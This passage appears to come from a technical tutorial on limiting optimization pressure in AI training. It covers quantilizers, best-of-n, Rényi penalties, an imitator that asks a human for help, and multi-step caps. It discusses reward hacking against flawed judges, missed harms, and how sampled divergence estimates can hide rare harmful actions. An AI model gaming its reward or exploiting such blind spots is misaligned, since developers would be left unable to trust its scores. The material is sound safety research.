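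In the database example, $c$ is 0 and $k$ is about 25 hours. For $q = 0.1$ the formula guarantees an average true utility of at least −240 hours, and the actual value is −239.8. The guarantee is almost exact because skipping the backup accounts for nearly all of the judge's error and gets the full tenfold increase.

The forum essay *when to use quantilization* warns that some mixtures of imitation and optimization don't cap the potential loss. Suppose an agent adds to each action's score a bonus for being common under the base policy, and then takes the same highest-scoring action every time. With a continuous range of actions, any single action has a base probability of zero, so the potential loss is unlimited.

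Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores. In Mountain Car, for example, the score was how far right the car had moved, while the real aim was to reach the finish quickly. Carey approximated a quantilizer by ranking human demonstrations by score and training a network to imitate the highest-scoring ones. There were 901 demonstrations for Mountain Car, 3,835 for Hopper (a one-legged robot) and 380 for a pinball game.

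On all three tasks, the quantilizers did better than reinforcement learning trained on the flawed score. A quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper, with $q = 0.01$, and quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. Pinball was the only task where the theory gave a guarantee. One difficulty is that a network trained on a few high-scoring demonstrations only approximates the quantilizer, so its density ratios can exceed $1/q$. With 380 demonstrations, the top 1% is fewer than four games.

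Carey also mentions that other researchers had independently arrived at quantilization for planning with a learned world model. Each plan's score is then the performance the model predicts for it, which makes the model a consequence judge.

### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ actions from the base policy and picks the one with the highest score. It can pick an action only if that action is among the draws, which has probability at most $n$ times the action's base probability. Expected harm is therefore at most $n$ times the base policy's, however heavy-tailed the scores or errors are.

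For continuous scores, Zhang and colleagues use the exact density ratio. An action that scores higher than a fraction $u$ of the base policy's actions becomes $n u^{n-1}$ times as common. The ratio is nearly $n$ at the very top and close to zero at the bottom. From this they compute that the Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$ is at most

$$\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln\frac{n^\alpha}{\alpha(n-1)+1},$$

which is below $\ln n$ at every order. For $n = 2$ that gives 0.29 nats at order 2.

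With the same cap, a quantilizer gets a somewhat higher score than best-of-$n$. If scores are normally distributed, the best of ten draws averages 1.54 standard deviations above the base policy, and a 0.1-quantilizer averages 1.75. Best-of-$n$ is simpler to run, because it needs only a few samples from an unchanged model and no estimate of where the top tenth begins.

It has the same weakness with common harms. On the database task, best-of-16 skips the backup whenever at least one of the sixteen draws does, which happens 56% of the time.

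### Training with a Rényi limit

Quantilizers and best-of-$n$ select among the base policy's actions. Zhang and colleagues instead change the penalty used in training. Under a limit on $D_\alpha$, they show that the policy with the highest average score has the form

$$\pi^*(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\,\big(U(a) - t\big)_+^{\frac{1}{\alpha-1}},$$

where the subscript means that negative values count as zero. (This assumes that the limit is too tight for the policy to use only top-scoring actions.) For each action, the optimal density ratio maximizes $(U - t)w - \lambda w^\alpha$. The number $t$ makes the probabilities sum to one, and $\lambda$ enforces the limit. Setting the derivative to zero gives the formula for scores above $t$, and actions that score below $t$ get no probability.

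The KL optimum multiplies each action's probability by $e^{U/\beta}$, whereas this one multiplies it by a power of the score's distance above $t$. Suppose $t$ is 0, an honest database move scores 10 and the false report scores 500. At order 2, the false report's multiplier is 50 times the honest move's. At order 3 the ratio is about 7, and under KL with $\beta = 1$ it is $e^{490}$. As the order goes to infinity, the exponent of the power goes to zero, so every action above $t$ gets the same boost and the policy becomes a quantilizer.

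Replacing the exponential with a power law limits the influence of extremely high scores. Zhang and colleagues credit the truncation with this effect, but the truncation removes low scores. They also point out that order 2, where the boost is proportional to $U - t$, corresponds to chi-squared preference optimization, which Huang and colleagues proposed in 2025 to prevent overoptimization.

At order 2, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality also gives a bound on true utility. Training can raise the average judge error by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X)}$, with the variance taken under the base policy, so true utility rises by at least the gain in score minus that amount. This bound covers both overrated actions and missed harms as long as the errors have a finite variance, but it may not guarantee any improvement. In the database example, the judge's error has a standard deviation of about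 109 hours and the score can rise by less than half a point, so the bound only limits the loss.

The theorem that Zhang and colleagues prove concerns scores whose tails satisfy

$$\Pr(|U - \mathbb{E}[U]| \ge x) \le 2\exp\!\big(-(x/K)^\theta\big)$$

for some $K$ and some $\theta > 0$, a class they call sub-Weibull. When $\theta$ is below 1 it includes heavy-tailed distributions. The policy's average score then exceeds the base policy's by at most

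$$C\Big(2^{1/\theta}\,\big[D_\alpha + C_{\alpha,\theta}\big]^{1/\theta} + 2\Big),$$

where $C$ measures the spread of the scores and $C_{\alpha,\theta}$ depends only on the order and the tail. For a fixed divergence, the score can't run away to infinity as it can under KL.

With $\theta = 1/2$ and order 2, even the smallest constants the proof allows give a limit of about 335 times $C$ for a policy identical to the base policy, whose real gain is zero. Hölder's inequality gives a much tighter limit for small budgets, but that limit grows exponentially with the divergence, while the theorem's grows like a power of it, so the theorem is better for large budgets.

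Power laws, including the Student-t error used throughout the earlier examples, are not sub-Weibull for any $\theta$ because some of their moments are infinite. Hölder's inequality does cover the Student-t error if the order is above 1.5. The theorem also limits only the proxy reward, which stays at an ordinary level when the judge misses a harm. The same theorem would apply to harm if harm were sub-Weibull, but the accident records make that doubtful.

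### A limit and a penalty are different

Such theorems assume a fixed limit on divergence. Training usually subtracts a penalty with a fixed weight $\beta$ instead, and the order of the divergence then matters much less than one might hope.

If a policy takes only actions from a group with base probability $p$, in the same relative proportions as the base policy, then every density ratio within the group is $1/p$ and the Rényi divergence is $\ln(1/p)$ at every order. A budget of 13.8 nats at any order therefore lets the policy always take an action that the base policy takes one time in a million.

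With heavy-tailed scores and a fixed penalty weight, the objective also has no maximum at any order. In the earlier Student-t example, the policy that always scores above 1,000 has the same objective value at every order as under KL, and higher thresholds raise that value further. A higher order increases the penalty on a policy that exploits the judge occasionally, but not on one that always does.

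A missed harm doesn't receive an extreme score, so we compare the penalty with the harmful action's advantage $a$ over the safe action. Switching entirely to the harmful action still improves the penalized objective once $a > \beta\ln(1/p_m)$, which is roughly the condition derived earlier for KL. A Rényi penalty does discourage the early stages of the switch, when the policy takes the harmful action only some of the time.

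### Experiments with Rényi penalties

Zhang and colleagues also trained policies with Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10 in the experiments where true quality collapsed under a KL penalty. They kept everything else the same, including $\beta = 1$ and the stretched scores. They sampled four responses per prompt in training and tested the policy every ten steps on 128 held-out prompts. The stronger reward model's score, called the gold reward, typically rose and then levelled off at every order above 1. It also kept rising along with the training score.

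The paper measures how much raising scores to the eighth power stretches the tails by averaging $e^{-0.4U}$ over the scores. Stretching made this average about 3.2 million times larger under the KL penalty and about $8 \times 10^{13}$ times larger under the order-2 penalty. Because the exponent is negative, these figures describe very low scores, not the upper tail that reward hacking exploits.

They repeated the test with heavy-tailed noise added to the scores, at four levels of heaviness, and the gold reward again rose and levelled off. The settings they list for these runs cover orders 2 to 10 and include no KL run for comparison.

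The attack on an unmodified reward model is more realistic. The attacking policy had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 5,000 prompts, with eight responses to each. With penalties of order 2 and 4, the reward model's score and a separate model's score of the decoded text tended to rise together, and the separate model's score then flattened out instead of falling. Extreme scores were also less common than with a KL penalty, especially at order 4.

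This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the order of the divergence is why the policies kept their quality. A Rényi divergence is never smaller than the KL divergence between the same policies, so with $\beta$ held at 1, raising the order also strengthens the penalty. The policies may have kept their quality because they moved less, and a KL penalty with a larger $\beta$ might have had the same effect. The reward models that supplied the "gold" scores may also share the errors of those used in training, and none of the runs involved a harmful action with an ordinary score.

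A high-order divergence is also hard to estimate from samples. In the table above, the order-2 policy with an expected harm of 463 hours uses its entire budget on an action that it takes about once in 2,160 responses. A developer who estimated the divergence from a few hundred responses would probably never see that action and would conclude that the policy had barely changed. Zhang and colleagues estimated the divergence on 16 prompts at each test to save computing time. Quantilizers and best-of-$n$ avoid this problem because their selection procedures cap the divergence whether or not anyone measures it.

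### An imitator that asks for help

All these limits are relative to the base policy, so they are much less useful if that policy is harmful. *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where trusted distributions are supposed to come from. The usual answer is to imitate trusted people, but as Cohen and colleagues argue, an imitator gives some probability to things those people would never do.

The proposed remedy is an imitator that deliberately underestimates the probability of each action. It keeps a set of models of the demonstrator that are plausible given the data, and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person for help.

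Suppose three models of an engineer moving a database remain plausible, and they assign probabilities of 0, 1% and 5% to skipping the backup. The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any of the models assigns to it, so it skips the backup with probability 0 and makes the backup with probability 95%. The other 5% of the time, it asks.

If the true model of the demonstrator is in the set, the imitator never gives any action more probability than the demonstrator does. A policy within 10 nats of the imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of the demonstrator, so the failure of the triangle inequality described earlier no longer matters. The policy also cannot take an action that the demonstrator would never take. Cohen and colleagues cite a theorem that the true model stays in the set forever with probability at least $1 - \delta$, if it was among the initial candidates and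 the threshold for dropping a model is low enough.

The improvement changes the base policy, but the limit is still on KL divergence. If trusted engineers delete a production database one time in a million, a KL limit relative to them still allows the policy to do it far more often. A density cap would work better with the new imitator, because the imitator's probabilities never exceed the demonstrator's. Capping each action at ten times the imitator's probability therefore also caps it at ten times the demonstrator's.

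Nobody can run this imitator yet, because it requires a search over an enormous class of models. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a set of networks might approximate it, but they are reluctant to rely on one where catastrophes are possible without a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant possibilities. They also accept that staying close to human behaviour could limit what a very capable system achieves.

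The requests for help become rarer with time. By the earlier theorem cited, the cubes of the request probabilities have a finite sum over all time. This is a fairly weak guarantee, because the total number of requests could still grow without limit, for example if the chance of asking at step $t$ fell just slightly faster than $1/t^{1/3}$. A person would also have to be available at every step and know the safe answer.

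### Benefit lost to a cap

A tight cap limits good actions as much as bad ones. Suppose scores are normal and the judge's forecasts are right except for missed harms, which average 0.01 standard deviations of score per action under the base policy. The table gives a quantilizer's guaranteed result for different values of $q$.

| Fraction $q$ | Average gain in score | Missed harm the cap allows | Guaranteed net result |
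|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 1.75 | 0.10 | 1.65 |
| 1/40 | 2.34 | 0.40 | 1.94 |
| 1/100 | 2.67 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| 1/1,000 | 3.37 | 10.00 | −6.63 |

As $q$ shrinks, the gain in score grows slowly while the permitted harm grows in proportion to $1/q$, so the best guarantee comes from quite mild optimization. The essay *when to use quantilization* argues more generally that if there is any hidden loss, pushing $q$ toward zero helps only in the unusual case where the score rises faster than $1/q$.

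To choose the best $q$, the developer needs an estimate of the average missed harm, and audits can provide one only if the harms are common enough to find. If the average were 0.001 instead of 0.01, the developer could select much more strictly.

People disagree about whether mild optimization is worthwhile. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum discussion, argues that a quantilizer needs many samples to achieve little optimization, and that a bigger model with more training would probably outcompete it. One reply is that quantilizers are meant to be safer than other optimizers, and suit tasks where the base policy is safe and moderate selection is enough. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is also pessimistic about optimizing less strongly in general. It expects such limits to reduce performance significantly, because they restrict all of an agent's planning,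 and doubts that they will be worth imposing.

That objection is strongest for a general-purpose agent. A tight cap loses almost no value in a database migration, because most of the base policy's attempts succeed and the best possible result is barely better than an ordinary one.

### Caps over many steps

A cap on each step of a task is much weaker than a cap on the whole task, because the factors multiply across steps. If a policy can double the probability of any action at every step, a particular sequence of twenty actions can become about a million ($2^{20}$) times as likely.

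Each token a language model writes is one step. In the earlier ten-token command, each token has a base probability of one in four, so the base model writes the whole command about once in a million tries. A cap of 2 per token lets the policy double each probability and write the command up to once in 1,024 tries. With a cap of 4, it can write the command every time.

The developer can avoid this by capping the plan as a whole. A consequence judge that scores complete plans before anything runs makes that possible, since the developer can draw ten plans from the base policy and carry out the one with the best forecast. No plan then becomes more than ten times as common, however many steps it has. (This assumes that the plan is fixed in advance. An agent that reacts to what it finds along the way makes new choices at every step.)

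But one cap then has to cover the whole task. If a task has a hundred steps and the total cap is 1,000, the policy can make its choices only about 7% more likely per step, on average, than the base policy does. An agent that needs to do slightly better than the base policy at every step soon reaches the cap. MIRI reports a related result by Taylor, that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

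Separate tasks are less of a problem because their expected harms add instead of multiplying. If each of a thousand database moves has a cap of ten, their total expected harm is at most ten times that of a thousand moves by the base policy.

Repeated training can compound increases in an action's probability. Suppose a developer trains a model to imitate its own best-of-4 outputs, then repeats the process with the result as the new base policy. Each round can at most quadruple the probability of any action, so ten rounds can raise it about a millionfold. The developer can prevent this by limiting the increase relative to the original base policy in every round, but that leaves later rounds almost no room to improve.
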